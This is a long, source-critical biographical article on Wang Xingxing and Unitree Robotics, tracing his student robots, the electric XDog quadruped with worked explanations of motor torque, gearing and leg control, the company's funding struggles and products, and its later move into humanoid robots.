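# Wang Xingxing: from the XDog student robot to Unitree Robotics

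## University training and first robots, 2009–2013

Wang Xingxing (王兴兴, born 1990) is a Chinese engineer from Ningbo, Zhejiang province, and the founder of Unitree Robotics (宇树科技), a company in Hangzhou that makes walking robots. Its first products were quadrupeds, commonly called robot dogs. Since 2023 it has also sold humanoids, and it supplies parts such as joint motors, mechanical hands and laser scanners. Humanoids brought in about 52 per cent of its product sales in 2025 and quadrupeds about 42 per cent, according to 宇树科技's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The prospectus lists Wang as chairman, general manager and chief technology officer.

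Wang founded Unitree in 2016, at 26, on the strength of XDog, a small electric robot dog he had built as a master's student. Some of the ideas behind it date from his undergraduate years at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in Hangzhou. The most famous legged robots of those years ran on pressurised oil, but Wang's ran on electric motors, which was a risky choice for mechanical reasons.

### Hydraulic legs

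A typical quadruped robot has three degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) in each leg, two at the hip and one at the knee. Each of the twelve joints needs an actuator, the part that moves it. Leg actuators must meet greater demands than those in a factory arm, which is bolted to the floor and follows a planned path. They have to hold up the body, swing the foot forward fast enough to catch a stumble, and absorb the impact of landing, all several times a second. They also add to the weight the robot has to carry.

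Around 2010 the strongest answer was hydraulic drive. An engine turns a pump that pressurises oil, and valves let the oil into a cylinder at the joint, where it pushes a piston. At 200 atmospheres, a piston with a face of one square centimetre pushes with a force equal to the weight of about 200 kilograms. The engine and pump sit in the body, so the legs can stay fairly light. BigDog, the best-known legged robot of the time, worked this way. Built by the American company Boston Dynamics, it weighed about 100 kilograms and carried a petrol engine. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026), a profile for *Time* magazine, traces Wang's interest in robots to the age of ten, when he saw television footage of early experiments by Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics.

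In an April 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*, Wang said he had decided before 2013 that hydraulics had no commercial future. He argued that hydraulic drive relies throughout on precision mechanical parts, so its cost never comes down, and that every hydraulic system leaks oil. These reasons are sound, but the date rests on his memory of a decade earlier. Hindsight may also have influenced his account, since Boston Dynamics had announced the end of its own hydraulic humanoid a few days before the interview.

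He also told the interviewer that electric drive is "all advantages and no disadvantages" compared with hydraulics. That greatly overstates the case for electric drive in 2012. An anonymous robotics engineer who annotated the interview for ChinaTalk points to years of slow progress in batteries and in motor power density (power relative to weight), and says electric humanoids became practical only around 2020 or 2021.

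### Torque, current and gears

The trouble with electric drive starts with a simple relation. The turning force of a motor, its torque, is roughly proportional to the current through its windings:

τ = K·i

Here τ is torque, i is current and K is a constant that depends on the motor's construction. More torque requires more current, and the windings heat up in proportion to the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Small motors work best spinning fast with little torque, but a leg joint needs high torque at low speed.

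A gearbox with ratio N multiplies torque by N and divides speed by N. It also makes the joint harder to move from outside, because anyone who pushes the foot has to spin the motor N times as fast as the joint. The inertia of the motor's rotor, felt at the joint, grows with N squared.

Take an invented but plausible motor that gives 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, carries 10 amperes continuously without overheating and spins at 3,000 revolutions a minute. Its steady torque is 1 newton-metre, enough to hold a one-kilogram bag at the end of a ten-centimetre stick. For comparison, 宇树科技 puts the maximum joint torque of the A1, a 12-kilogram robot dog from 2020, at about 33.5 newton-metres. Ignoring friction, two gearboxes would give:

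| Gear ratio | Steady joint torque | Joint speed | Rotor inertia felt at the joint | Current needed for 33.5 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 N·m | 500 rpm | 36 times | 56 A |
| 60 | 60 N·m | 50 rpm | 3,600 times | 5.6 A |

The 60:1 gearbox provides more than enough torque, but the joint turns at only 300 degrees a second, so a 60-degree swing takes at least a fifth of a second. Worse, the leg is stiff because the motor cannot spin backwards quickly enough to give way when the foot hits the ground, and the gear teeth take the shock. The 6:1 gearbox makes the leg quick and yielding, but reaching 33.5 newton-metres takes 56 amperes and produces about 31 times as much heat as the motor's steady load. The windings can withstand that only in short bursts.

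Many electric robot dogs now get round this with quasi-direct drive, which combines a motor that produces a lot of torque for its weight, a low gear ratio, and electronics that can deliver large currents briefly and precisely. Size also matters, because doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy and its levers twice as long. Its joints then need sixteen times the torque, but a motor scaled up in the same way produces only about eight times as much. It was therefore far easier to start with electric drive on a small dog than on a machine the size of BigDog, and a student could afford only a small one.

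### Zhejiang Sci-Tech University

Wang enrolled in 2009 to study mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics and control. This is nearly ideal training for building a robot leg alone, because it covers the joint, the circuit board and the software.

The firmest evidence about these years comes from the university. The June 2025 issue of its alumni magazine opens with a graduation address, 陈's *以衣载道 与梦同行* (2025), in which the university's president, Chen Wenxing, holds up Wang and Chen Li, another founding member of Unitree, as models for the new graduates. A later article in the issue lists both men as 2013 graduates, Wang in mechatronic engineering and Chen Li in mechanical design. It also reports that university officials visited Unitree that month and gave the two men their old library records. The book Wang had borrowed most often was on artificial intelligence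 techniques for game programming. The university chose this detail after he became famous, but the loans date from his student days, so they are better evidence of an early interest in AI than anything he has said since. At the same meeting, Wang said that a student research grant from a scheme called Xinmiao ("new shoots") had been an important help in his early robot work.

The robot most often mentioned from this period is a small two-legged one that Wang built in his first year. *机器人的价格屠夫* (2024), a Chongqing newspaper article whose title means "the price butcher of robots", says he made it with a hand drill and scrap material for 200 yuan, about 30 US dollars. In Our China Story's *Unitree founder Wang Xingxing*, he says he had a small hand drill, a file and scissors, and that he bought some cheap parts and scavenged the rest. Most accounts put the cost at 200 yuan, though one says "more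 than 100".

The agreement between these accounts is weak evidence, because they all repeat Wang's own story. Campbell carefully introduces the robot with "he says". There is no strong reason to doubt that it existed, and whether it cost 100 or 200 yuan makes no difference to the engineering. The profiles don't describe how well it walked, which would be more interesting to know, but they do record the lesson Wang took from it. In the Chongqing article he jokes about his own stinginess, and the writer reports his view that a robot should cost no more to make than an electric fan. By then he was selling robot dogs for under 10,000 yuan, so the anecdote also suited his business.

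Profiles also credit Wang with a force-feedback device for the finger and a first patent during his undergraduate years. A force-feedback device pushes back against the hand so that the wearer seems to touch a remote or virtual object. Whatever the details of Wang's version, this type of machine is relevant to robot legs because its motor has to produce a chosen force while the finger moves it, and a stiff, heavily geared joint is poorly suited to that.

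### The motor controller

For his final-year project, Wang worked on a controller for a brushless motor. It was probably the most useful of his university projects.

In an ordinary brushed motor, sliding contacts reverse the current in the windings as the shaft turns, so that the magnetic pull always acts in the right direction. The contacts spark, wear out and waste power. A brushless motor uses electronics to switch the current instead. Its magnets sit on the rotor, and its windings, usually in three groups, stay still. If the motor were connected directly to a battery, without the electronics, it would jerk to one position and stop.

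The controller uses sensors to measure the angle of the rotor. A small processor works out which windings should carry current at that angle, and power transistors connect those windings to one side of the battery or the other. The transistors also switch on and off thousands of times a second, and the share of time they are on sets the average voltage, and through it the current. This is called pulse-width modulation. *Drive System Design and Drive Optimization for the Brushless DC Motor (BLDCM)*, a 2023 student project with an adviser at Zhejiang University, uses the same parts: transistor drivers, a circuit for pulse-width modulation, and three Hall sensors, which detect the rotor's position from its magnetic field. The student built the system on a circuit board and compared different ways of starting the motor and controlling its speed, which is a reasonable amount of work for an undergraduate.

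A leg joint is harder to drive than a fan or propeller, which needs little more than steady speed in one direction. It spends much of its time nearly still under load, reverses at every step, and has to deliver the right force. Because motor torque is proportional to current (τ = K·i), a controller that measures and regulates current also regulates torque. If the gear ratio is low, little of that torque is lost to friction before it reaches the foot. Software can then make the leg behave like a spring, soft on landing and firm on push-off, without a physical spring. Industrial drives of the period could control torque well, but they were typically boxes built for factory cabinets, and a quadruped has to carry twelve. Designing a small, cheap controller therefore removed one of the main obstacles to an electric robot dog.

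It is unclear whether Wang saw it that way as an undergraduate. The profiles give little beyond the subject of the project, so it is also unclear whether his controller regulated torque or only speed. The skill remained relevant to his later work. 宇树科技 describes the company as committed to electric drive from its founding in 2016, and lists the motor drive first among the robot parts that the company developed itself.

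### The English paper and the move to Shanghai

Wang wanted to take a master's degree at Zhejiang University, which is also in Hangzhou and ranks among the best in China. According to the introduction to the interview in ChinaTalk, he missed out on a place because of his poor English and went to Shanghai University instead. Applicants for a master's in engineering normally sit four papers in a national entrance examination: politics, a foreign language, mathematics and a specialist subject. They have to reach a minimum mark in every paper as well as in the total, so a high mark in mathematics cannot make up for failing English. Those who miss their first choice can apply for places that other universities have left unfilled.

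An English mark of 28 has become associated with Wang's 2013 entrance examination, probably wrongly. It comes from pieces such as *90后新首富* (2026), a profile on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网) that has his English mark in its headline. The text gives 28 as his worst English result as a student and does not connect it to the entrance examination. Several profiles repeat Wang's recollection that he passed English three times in his three years of high school. None of these accounts gives his mark in the 2013 examination.

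Our China Story says Wang failed to get into Zhejiang University after high school and went to Zhejiang Sci-Tech instead. The usual account places the rejection four years later, when he applied for a master's degree. Both could be true, but only the usual account explains why he left Hangzhou, where he was already settled, for Shanghai.

Wang started at Shanghai University in 2013, again in mechatronics. Deep News' *Wang Xingxing Responds to Viral Master's Thesis on Robotics* (2025) reports his later remarks that he had the idea for his robot dog that year and had thought of dropping out to start a business. According to the Chongqing article, which also mentions this wish, he did not pursue it because he had no customers or investors. He also had no robot dog to show yet, and XDog took him the next two years.

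## The XDog robot at Shanghai University, 2013–2016

The earliest published description of XDog appeared on 11 March 2016 in *Video Friday*, a weekly round-up of robot videos in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Evan Ackerman and Erico Guizzo, who wrote it, credit Wang with designing and building the robot, with support from his adviser, Jia Wenchuan. XDog was a small electric quadruped with twelve motors, three to a leg. It had force sensors on its feet, angle sensors at its joints and an inertial measurement unit, which senses how the body tilts and accelerates. Its top speed was about 0.6 metres a second, roughly half a person's walking pace. Wang told the magazine that XDog "has just been born". He was still working on its walk and hoped to make it run and jump.

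Engineers at China's National University of Defense Technology also gave the name XDog to a different robot. Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe it in their paper *Mechanical Design of A Modular Quadruped Robot*.

### Drone motors in the legs

Wang's biography for a 2024 robotics conference, ICRA 2024's *Xingxing Wang*, describes XDog's motors as low-cost brushless ones with an external rotor. This is the flat type that turns the propellers of drones and model aircraft. In many electric motors the magnets spin inside the windings. In an outer-rotor motor the windings sit in the middle and the magnets line a ring that spins around them, so the magnetic force acts further from the axis. For a given force on each square centimetre of magnet, the torque follows

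τ ∝ r²·L

Here r is the radius of the gap between magnets and windings, and L is the length of the motor along its shaft. Torque grows with the square of r because a larger radius gives both a longer lever and a larger area of magnet. The weight of the magnets and copper grows only with r·L. A motor twice as wide and half as long weighs about the same, gives twice the torque, and needs only half the gear ratio to move the same leg.

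Drone makers want torque for a similar reason. A large propeller turns fairly slowly, and a gearbox would add weight. Their demand had made these motors cheap, but using one in a leg creates two problems. A leg motor holding up a standing robot has to shed its heat without the airflow that a propeller provides. The usual drone controller also has no angle sensor. It infers the rotor's position from the voltage that the spinning magnets induce in the windings, and there is no such voltage at a standstill. Wang needed drivers that could control the motor at rest, so he made his own, which his undergraduate controller project had prepared him to do. He also did the mechanical design and wrote the control software.

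Estimates of XDog's cost range from a little over 10,000 yuan to about 20,000, or roughly 1,600 to 3,200 US dollars at the time. Even 20,000 yuan would have allowed less than 1,700 yuan for each of the twelve joints, leaving nothing for the battery, computer and frame. These estimates probably cover only parts. Wang's labour was free, whereas a company would have had to pay for labour, a workshop and failed versions.

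### From sensor reading to motor current

XDog's sensors suit a standard method of controlling legged robots, in which a computer repeats the same calculation hundreds of times a second. Wang's code may have differed in detail.

At the start of each cycle, the computer uses the joint angles and the known lengths of the leg segments to work out where every foot is relative to the body. The inertial unit measures the body's tilt, and the force sensors show which feet are carrying weight. A foot that hits a bump lands earlier than planned, and its leg must immediately stop swinging and start pushing.

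For a leg in the air, the computer has to choose a landing point. The classic rule comes from the hopping machines that Marc Raibert built in the 1980s, before he founded Boston Dynamics:

x = v·T/2 + k·(v − v*)

The foot should land a distance x = vT/2 + k(v − v*) ahead of the hip, where v is the robot's speed, v* is its target speed, T is the time the foot will spend on the ground, and k is a constant that the engineer tunes. With the first term alone, the body passes evenly over the foot and keeps its speed. The second term puts the foot further forward when the robot is going too fast, which slows it down. If the robot is moving at its target speed of 0.6 metres a second and each foot spends 0.3 seconds on the ground, the foot should land 9 centimetres ahead of the hip. If a shove raises the speed to 0.8 metres a second and k is 0.1 seconds, the distance grows to 14 centimetres.

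For a leg on the ground, the computer calculates how hard the foot should push. The foot has to carry its share of the weight, and if the body is tipping to the left, the left feet push harder. The torque this takes at a joint is the force multiplied by the distance between the joint and the line along which the force acts. Dividing the torque by the gear ratio N and the motor constant K gives the current:

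i = τ/(N·K)

The motor driver then adjusts its voltage pulses until the measured current matches this target, which happens well before the next cycle begins.

The torque a robot's knee needs depends heavily on posture. Suppose a robot weighs 10 kilograms, its thighs and shins are each 20 centimetres long, and each foot stands directly below its hip (these figures are illustrative, not XDog's). It uses the invented motor from the earlier comparison of gearboxes, with a 6:1 ratio, so each ampere produces 0.6 newton-metres at the joint. If the thigh leans 30 degrees from the vertical, the knee sits 10 centimetres to the side of the line between foot and hip. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs take turns carrying the body, so each leg on the ground bears half the weight, or 49 newtons, and its knee needs 49 × 0.10 = 4.9 newton-metres.

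| Situation | Force on one foot | Knee's distance from the line of force | Knee torque | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on four legs | 24.5 N | 10 cm | 2.5 N·m | 4.1 A |
| Trotting | 49 N | 10 cm | 4.9 N·m | 8.2 A |
| Trotting in a deep crouch, thigh at 60 degrees | 49 N | 17 cm | 8.5 N·m | 14 A |
| Landing with three times the trotting load | 147 N | 10 cm | 14.7 N·m | 24.5 A |

This motor can carry 10 amperes continuously, so the robot can keep trotting on fairly straight legs without overheating, but not in a crouch. The landing produces nine times the heat of the ordinary trot, but only for an instant. Running and jumping, which Wang in March 2016 still hoped to add, consist largely of such peaks.

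### The prize, the video and the thesis

Wang delayed his graduation in 2015. That year XDog won a second prize of 80,000 yuan (about 12,700 US dollars) in a Shanghai robot design competition, according to *Who is Wang Xingxing, 35-year-old CEO behind Unitree humanoid bots?* (Lam, 2025). The prize was at least four times what the robot had cost. Some version of XDog therefore existed by 2015, although *Unitree Robotics develops personal robot dogs that can jog with you* (Li, 2021), a profile, dates the robot to 2016. The version that won the prize may have been less capable, or Wang may have rebuilt it afterwards. Either would explain why he called XDog newborn in March 2016.

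The online video came next and drew buyers and investors as well as robot enthusiasts. One later profile dates the video to April 2016 and the notice in Spectrum to June, but the March column rules this out.

The video was full of references to Boston Dynamics, and Wang told IEEE Spectrum why. "Marc Raibert from Boston Dynamics is my idol," he said, adding that the company's papers had helped him design XDog, though he named none. He could draw on this work despite rejecting hydraulics, because a rule such as Raibert's for placing the feet works whatever moves the leg. In the same interview he complained that Boston Dynamics' quadrupeds were large and expensive. He wanted to make simpler, smaller ones that could carry things for ordinary people or keep them company. The interview is better evidence of his early aims than the later profiles, because he had no company to promote yet.

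Li's profile also describes XDog walking, running and jumping. Wang may have added running and jumping between March and his graduation later in 2016, or he may have overstated the robot's abilities when he described them to Li five years later.

The title of his master's thesis, also from 2016, translates roughly as "Development and Testing of a New Electric-Driven Quadruped Robot". Michael Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Wang cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including early versions of its Cheetah robot, and called the MIT lab's contributions "pioneering". Wang also cited a paper by Gavin Kenneally of the University of Pennsylvania and suggested that his own findings might be useful in "defense, security, family and education". He did not mention defence to Spectrum. Engineering theses often list every conceivable use, though, so its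 mention in the thesis is weak evidence that he had military customers in mind.

The thesis attracted wide attention in October 2025, when someone found it online. Fast Technology's *Netizens have dug up the master's thesis of Yushu CEO Wang Xingxing* (2025) presented it as a bold bet on electric drive and reported that XDog is displayed prominently at the front of the exhibition hall of Unitree (Yushu in Chinese). Wang was responding to this attention when he said he already had the idea in 2013. The thesis is a better guide to the idea's origins, because in it he named the people whose work he was using.

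### The claim to have pioneered cheap legged robots

The conference biography credits Wang with "pioneering the technology of low-cost, high-performance footed robots". This would be false if it referred to electric legged robots in general. Sony began selling Aibo, a small electric robot dog that could not run, in 1999. In 2013, the year Wang started his master's degree, Kitano, Hirose and colleagues in Tokyo presented a light electric quadruped in *Development of Lightweight Sprawling-type Quadruped Robot TITAN-XIII and its Dynamic Walking*.

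MIT's Cheetah is a more serious rival, because it combined electric drive with speed. The MIT lab was working on the central problem before Wang reached Shanghai. In an MIT thesis, *Design of a low-mass high-torque brushless motor for application in quadruped robotics*, Farve (2012) set out to design a motor for what the group hoped would be the fastest electric quadruped. She identified the same limits that Wang faced: motor torque, weight and power lost as heat. By September 2014 the second Cheetah was bounding across grass on battery power at about 4.5 metres a second, more than seven times XDog's speed in March 2016. In 2015 it jumped over hurdles about 45 centimetres high while running.

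Wang prefers to compare XDog with Boston Dynamics. Lam quotes him as saying that when he was making XDog, around 2013 to 2015, the American company "had not even figured out electric actuators". That fits the machines it had shown in public, but he could not have known what it was building in private. In June 2016, three months after XDog appeared in Spectrum, Boston Dynamics unveiled SpotMini, an all-electric quadruped that must have been in development for some time. The company switched from hydraulic to electric drive in 2016 for its robot dogs and in 2024 for its humanoid, though Fast Technology gives only the later date. XDog probably did reach the public before Boston Dynamics' first all-electric dog, but MIT had shown one before either of them.

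Wang has a better case on price, because he adapted motors that factories were already making in quantity, while the Cheetah team designed special ones. But several groups were evidently developing small, cheap electric quadrupeds at about the same time. MIT engineers presented the Super Mini Cheetah in 2015 as a small, low-cost quadruped. About five weeks after XDog appeared, Guizzo (2016) featured an MIT "Mini Cheetah" in *Video Friday*, three years before the better-known robot of that name. At Pennsylvania, Kenneally and his colleagues were also putting motors directly in the legs and eliminating heavy gearboxes. XDog may have been the cheapest of these robots, but its speed of 0.6 metres a second did not yet justify the "high-performance" part of the claim.

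How much of the design was Wang's own is less certain. The introduction to his 2024 interview credits him with designing the hardware and control algorithms independently. The engineer who annotated the interview for ChinaTalk objects that much of both came from published work by Sangbae Kim at MIT and Dan Koditschek at Pennsylvania. Both accounts could be true if Wang drew the parts and wrote the code himself but followed principles he had read about, as the citations in his thesis suggest. Kim's lab is the likelier source for the basic layout because Martina dates the Pennsylvania advance to 2016, by which time XDog had won its prize, although Wang may have known the Pennsylvania group's earlier work.

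This was not improper, because the American researchers published their results for others to use, even though the US military had paid for much of the work, and Wang acknowledged his sources. Ben Katz, who helped develop MIT's 2019 Mini Cheetah, also told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series match it almost to the millimetre. His complaint concerns products that Unitree designed years after XDog, which was built before the Mini Cheetah and so could not have been copied from it.

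Wang's strongest claim is that he built XDog almost alone. Farve's thesis covered only the motor of a robot that a whole laboratory was building, whereas Wang took on the motor drivers, the legs and the software, and kept the cost to a few thousand dollars. He could do so partly because he relied on the drone industry for the hardest component and took much of the theory from other people's papers. He still had to make cheap parts work together as a walking robot, which was also the skill he would need to manufacture one.

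## DJI, the founding of Unitree and the robot-dog years, 2016–2022

Within six months of XDog's appearance in IEEE Spectrum, Wang had finished his master's degree, joined and left the Shenzhen drone maker DJI, and registered his own company. Profiles differ on the order of events.

### Two months at DJI

The most reliable founding date for Unitree is 26 August 2016, given in the company's prospectus. Li, who interviewed Wang in 2021, writes that he left DJI in May to launch Unitree, after two months in the job. That would mean he joined DJI in March, when he was still telling Spectrum about his work on XDog's walk. Counting back two months from the August founding date puts his start in late June, which fits a summer graduation much better. Some retellings add another month in Shenzhen before he returned to Hangzhou, which would mean he joined by late May.

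| 2016 | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| March | Spectrum features XDog | Dated column |
| May or June | Wang finishes his degree | Inferred; only the year is certain |
| About June and July | He works at DJI | His "two months", counted back from August |
| Late July or August | He resigns and returns to Hangzhou | Inferred |
| 26 August | He registers the company | Prospectus |
| October | Yang Zhiyu, an engineer, joins him | Prospectus |

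Foreign readers had seen XDog in March, probably before Wang started at DJI. He may well have taken the job with some publicity but no money, while interest in China was still building. His biography for ICRA 2024 is consistent with this, since it says the press coverage came "at the same time" as the job. The usual account puts the publicity later. The newsletter article *Unitree Robotics a rising force* says that investors rejected XDog at one pitch session after another and Wang took the DJI job, then a video of the robot spread abroad a few months later and buyers and investors came to him. Pandaily's *From Robot Dogs to Humanoids* gives much the same account and adds that companies offered to buy his design.

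Almost nothing is known about what Wang did at DJI. Pandaily and South China Morning Post's *Wang Xingxing* both call him an engineer, without naming a product or a team. He already knew about drone motors when he joined, having built XDog around them.

Wang's biography in the prospectus starts in August 2016 and omits DJI. The prospectus lists a job that one of his colleagues held for about half a year, so it doesn't leave out all short jobs. But Wang's two months at DJI a decade ago would hardly matter to an investor, and he spoke openly to Li about the job. Caixin Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree's IPO Prospectus Reveals Heavyweight Tech Backers* (2026) noted that DJI had missed out on the gains from Unitree's listing, which valued the company at 42 billion yuan.

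### The first 2 million yuan

Wang registered the company alone, with capital of 100,000 yuan, or about 15,000 US dollars. Chinese law let founders pay in their capital after registration, and the company's articles gave Wang until August 2025. He paid 30,000 yuan in April 2018 and the other 70,000 in December 2021.

The money he actually started with came from XDog's competition prize and from Yin Fangming, co-president of the educational robot company Roobo, who had noticed XDog online. Yin invested 2 million yuan, about 300,000 dollars, for a reported 15 per cent of the company. If he received new shares, the implied value is:

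2,000,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 13.3 million yuan

That figure includes Yin's own 2 million, so he was valuing Wang's skills, plans and prototype at about 11.3 million yuan. That was generous for a new graduate with a 50-square-metre office and a robot that walked at half a person's pace. The 15 per cent comes from press accounts, but the prospectus does show that Yin sat on the board until August 2024. Wang was the only individual among the registered shareholders at the start of 2023, so if Yin still had a stake then, he held it through a company or a fund.

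### Unpaid wages and new investors

Two million yuan does not fund a robotics company for long. Suppose, using invented but modest figures, that six people cost the company 15,000 yuan a month each, and that parts and rent cost another 30,000. The company would spend 120,000 yuan a month and, starting from October 2016, run out of money in less than 17 months, at about the end of February 2018.

Accounts of the company's cash crisis date it to about that time, in early 2018. Wang told Li that at times during the first three years "we could not even pay the salaries of our employees". The prospectus dates the first product, a robot dog called Laikago, to 2017, but Wang said revenue arrived only at the end of 2018. So for perhaps a year, Unitree had a robot but almost no revenue. The 30,000 yuan that Wang paid in that April would have covered about a week of the hypothetical budget.

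He credited the rescue to those first revenues and to further investors, whom he did not name to Li. But investors reportedly turned him down again in 2019. They had some reason to be cautious, since Boston Dynamics, the most famous company in the field, was founded in 1992 and was only then bringing its first commercial robot to market.

Unitree raised larger sums from 2020. According to Li, it closed a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large sale of shares to venture funds, in February 2021. The investors included Sequoia Capital China, Shunwei Capital and Decent Capital, and the company had more than 100 employees that year. Funding this growth reduced Wang's stake. At the start of 2023 he held 36 per cent of the company in his own name, a vehicle for staff shares held 9 per cent, and sixteen outside investors held the other 55 per cent.

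Three colleagues from the lean years still run much of the company and sit on its board:

- Yang Zhiyu arrived in October 2016, less than two months after the registration, and leads mechanical design.
- Zhang Yangguang, who had worked on algorithms at two Beijing companies, joined in January 2018 and leads algorithms and software.
- Chen Li, Wang's contemporary at Zhejiang Sci-Tech, joined in May 2018 and leads sales and service. The university calls him a founding member, although he arrived some 20 months after the founding.

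Zhang and Chen both joined around the time of the cash crisis, so Wang evidently kept hiring through it. He could offer shares as well as wages. Over about four years from September 2017, the company gave Yang and 16 other employees the right to buy shares at one yuan for each yuan of registered capital. Granting such rights requires no cash, and it gives engineers a reason to stay when their pay is late.

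### From Laikago to Go1

Laikago was a complete redesign of XDog for sale to customers. AlienGo followed in 2019 with a new high-torque motor and a one-piece body that could take falls and collisions. The prospectus gives these figures for AlienGo and its successors:

| Robot | Year | Standing size (length × width × height) | Weight | Top speed | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlienGo | 2019 | 65 × 31 × 60 cm | 21.5 kg | 1.5 m/s | Runs, jumps, climbs 25-degree slopes |
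| A1 | 2020 | 50 × 30 × 40 cm | 12 kg | 3.3 m/s | Walks, dances, runs customers' own software |
| Go1 | 2021 | 64.5 × 28 × 40 cm | 12 kg | 3.7 m/s | Also avoids obstacles and follows its owner |
| B1 | 2022 | 113 × 47 × 64 cm | 50 kg | Not given | Carries more than 20 kg over rough ground |

A1 was more than five times as fast as XDog had been in March 2016. Go1's top speed is less certain. Li reported 17 kilometres an hour in 2021, but the prospectus gives about 3.7 metres a second, or 13 kilometres an hour. The prospectus is the safer source because the company and its directors are legally responsible for its contents.

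Unitree's prices fell faster than its robots' speeds rose. The A1 cost $10,000. A year later, the basic Go1 cost $2,700, or 16,000 yuan in China, which is within the range of estimates for XDog's parts alone. Wang told Li that Unitree had upgraded all of the robot's "internal organs".

The comparison makes Go1 look slightly cheaper than it was, because owners could install new control software on A1 but not on the basic Go1. Laboratories that wanted to do this had to buy the Edu version for 8,500 dollars, only 15 per cent less than A1 and about three times the price of the basic Go1. The Edu version also had a bigger battery and better sensors, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so Unitree seems to have charged extra for a robot that researchers could program.

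### Why laboratories bought them

Before companies sold such robots, a research group that wanted to study walking usually had to build a machine first, as Wang had. XDog took him about two years. With a ready-made dog, a group could start on its own question within weeks, provided that the robot gave it direct control over the joints. A common way of providing this is to let the user's program send each motor a command of the form:

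τ = τ₀ + k·(q* − q) + d·(ω* − ω)

Here q and ω are the joint's measured angle and speed, q* and ω* are the program's target values, and τ₀ is any extra torque it commands. The constant k sets how stiff the joint is, and d sets how strongly it damps movement. If k is 20 newton-metres per radian and a bump pushes the knee 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from its target, the motor pushes back with 2 newton-metres. By sending new targets hundreds of times a second, a researcher can test a different way of walking without changing the hardware.

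Universities and laboratories were good customers for a young company because they wrote their own software and did not need the robot to do a useful job. A factory that buys an inspection robot expects it to work from the first day. Published research also helped sell the robot, because a group that wants to compare its results with a paper's has a reason to buy the same model.

The share of Unitree's early income that came from researchers is uncertain. Wang told Li that most revenue came from selling robots and a small part from performances at private events, but he did not break down sales by type of buyer. Programming access was a selling point of both AlienGo and A1, and the household market was still small, so laboratories were probably the main customers until at least 2021.

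### Motors, gears and controllers

Unitree developed its own motor drives from the start, and by 2019 it had its own high-torque motor. It also designs its own gearboxes. Developing these parts in-house made more sense for a robot dog than for most products, because every dog contains twelve actuators, though it looks extravagant for a small company that could not always pay its staff.

Suppose a ready-made actuator costs 2,000 yuan. Designing one and tooling up for it costs 1.5 million yuan, after which each copy costs 600. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is general. The company recovers its outlay after n actuators:

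n = 1,500,000 ÷ (2,000 − 600) ≈ 1,070

That is only about 90 dogs. A company that needed one motor per product would have to sell more than a thousand products to get there. Go1 sold for 16,000 yuan, or 1,333 yuan for each of its 12 joints, so it could not have used the 2,000-yuan actuator.

Weilan, a Chinese rival, introduced its Alpha Dog in March 2021 at 16,000 yuan, the same price as Unitree's Go1. Li reported later that year that Weilan had raised the price to 29,900 yuan and blamed the cost of raw materials. Unitree's control over its own parts may have helped it keep the Go1 at 16,000 yuan, although it may also have accepted a thinner margin.

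According to its prospectus, Unitree assembles complete robots and core components itself, but orders most mechanical parts from suppliers, who make them to its specifications. Outside companies also mount the electronics on its circuit boards and mould its plastics. Unitree keeps design and final assembly in-house, so it can change a motor, its gears and its controller together.

Unitree was still unprofitable in 2022, when it lost 22.1 million yuan. Much of the loss came from a one-off accounting charge for staff shares, but the adjusted loss was still 8.1 million yuan. Cheap parts, sales to laboratories and a good deal of help from its investors had kept the company going.

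### The copycat charge

Li's profile opens with Wang admitting that most people considered Unitree a copycat of Boston Dynamics. Go1 did look like Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, which cost $74,500, nearly 28 times as much. Wang replied that Boston Dynamics' robots were "undeniably more capable" but the companies were not direct competitors. Spot worked in industry, whereas Go1 was for individuals who wanted a companion on a walk or help carrying groceries. He added that Unitree had released at least one or two products a year, while Boston Dynamics had taken five years to put Spot on sale.

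This is a better response to a charge of competing with Boston Dynamics than to a charge of copying it. It was at least consistent with the simpler, smaller robots he described to Spectrum in 2016.

The claim about separate markets proved less accurate. In 2022 Unitree released B1, a 50-kilogram robot dog used for industrial inspection, one of Spot's main jobs. Consumers also adopted robot dogs more slowly than Wang expected. In 2021 he thought the robots would be roaming China's streets in about two years. Unitree's worldwide quadruped sales in 2023 were 119 million yuan, or fewer than 12,000 robots even if every buyer had chosen the cheapest model.

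Ben Katz's complaint about the Go series and MIT's Mini Cheetah is more specific. Wang's distinction between industry and consumers does not answer it, because the Mini Cheetah was a small, cheap research robot, much closer to Go1 than Spot was. If Katz is right that the dimensions are nearly identical, the match is unlikely to be an accident. It would also have been useful, since control software transfers more easily between robots with legs of the same length. But to bring the price down to 2,700 dollars, Unitree still had to make the motors and gearboxes cheaply and in quantity.

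## Humanoid robots, the stock listing and Wang's role, 2023–2026

For most of Unitree's first seven years, Wang refused to build a humanoid. He has since said that he thought AI was too weak to make one useful, and that large language models changed his mind. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about two months after Tesla showed a prototype of its humanoid, Optimus. Unitree released H1, a full-size humanoid, in August 2023. In October 2026, Wang said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough", according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

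There were also mechanical reasons to start with dogs. An upright robot behaves like a broomstick balanced on a palm. If its ankles do nothing to correct a small lean, the lean grows as

x = x₀·cosh(t/T), with T = √(h/g)

Here x₀ is how far the robot's centre of mass starts from the balance point, x is the distance after t seconds, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. If h is 0.9 metres, T is about 0.3 seconds, and a one-centimetre error grows to 14 centimetres within a second. That is roughly the distance from ankle to toe, so the robot is about to fall. A dog standing on four feet does not have this problem because its base is wide.

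Unitree could use what it had learned from making motors, gearboxes and drives for its robot dogs, so trying a humanoid cost Wang less than it would have cost a newcomer. Humanoids were a small business at first, with revenue of only 3 million yuan in 2023, according to Unitree's prospectus. In 2024 Unitree released the smaller G1, and humanoid revenue rose to 107 million yuan.

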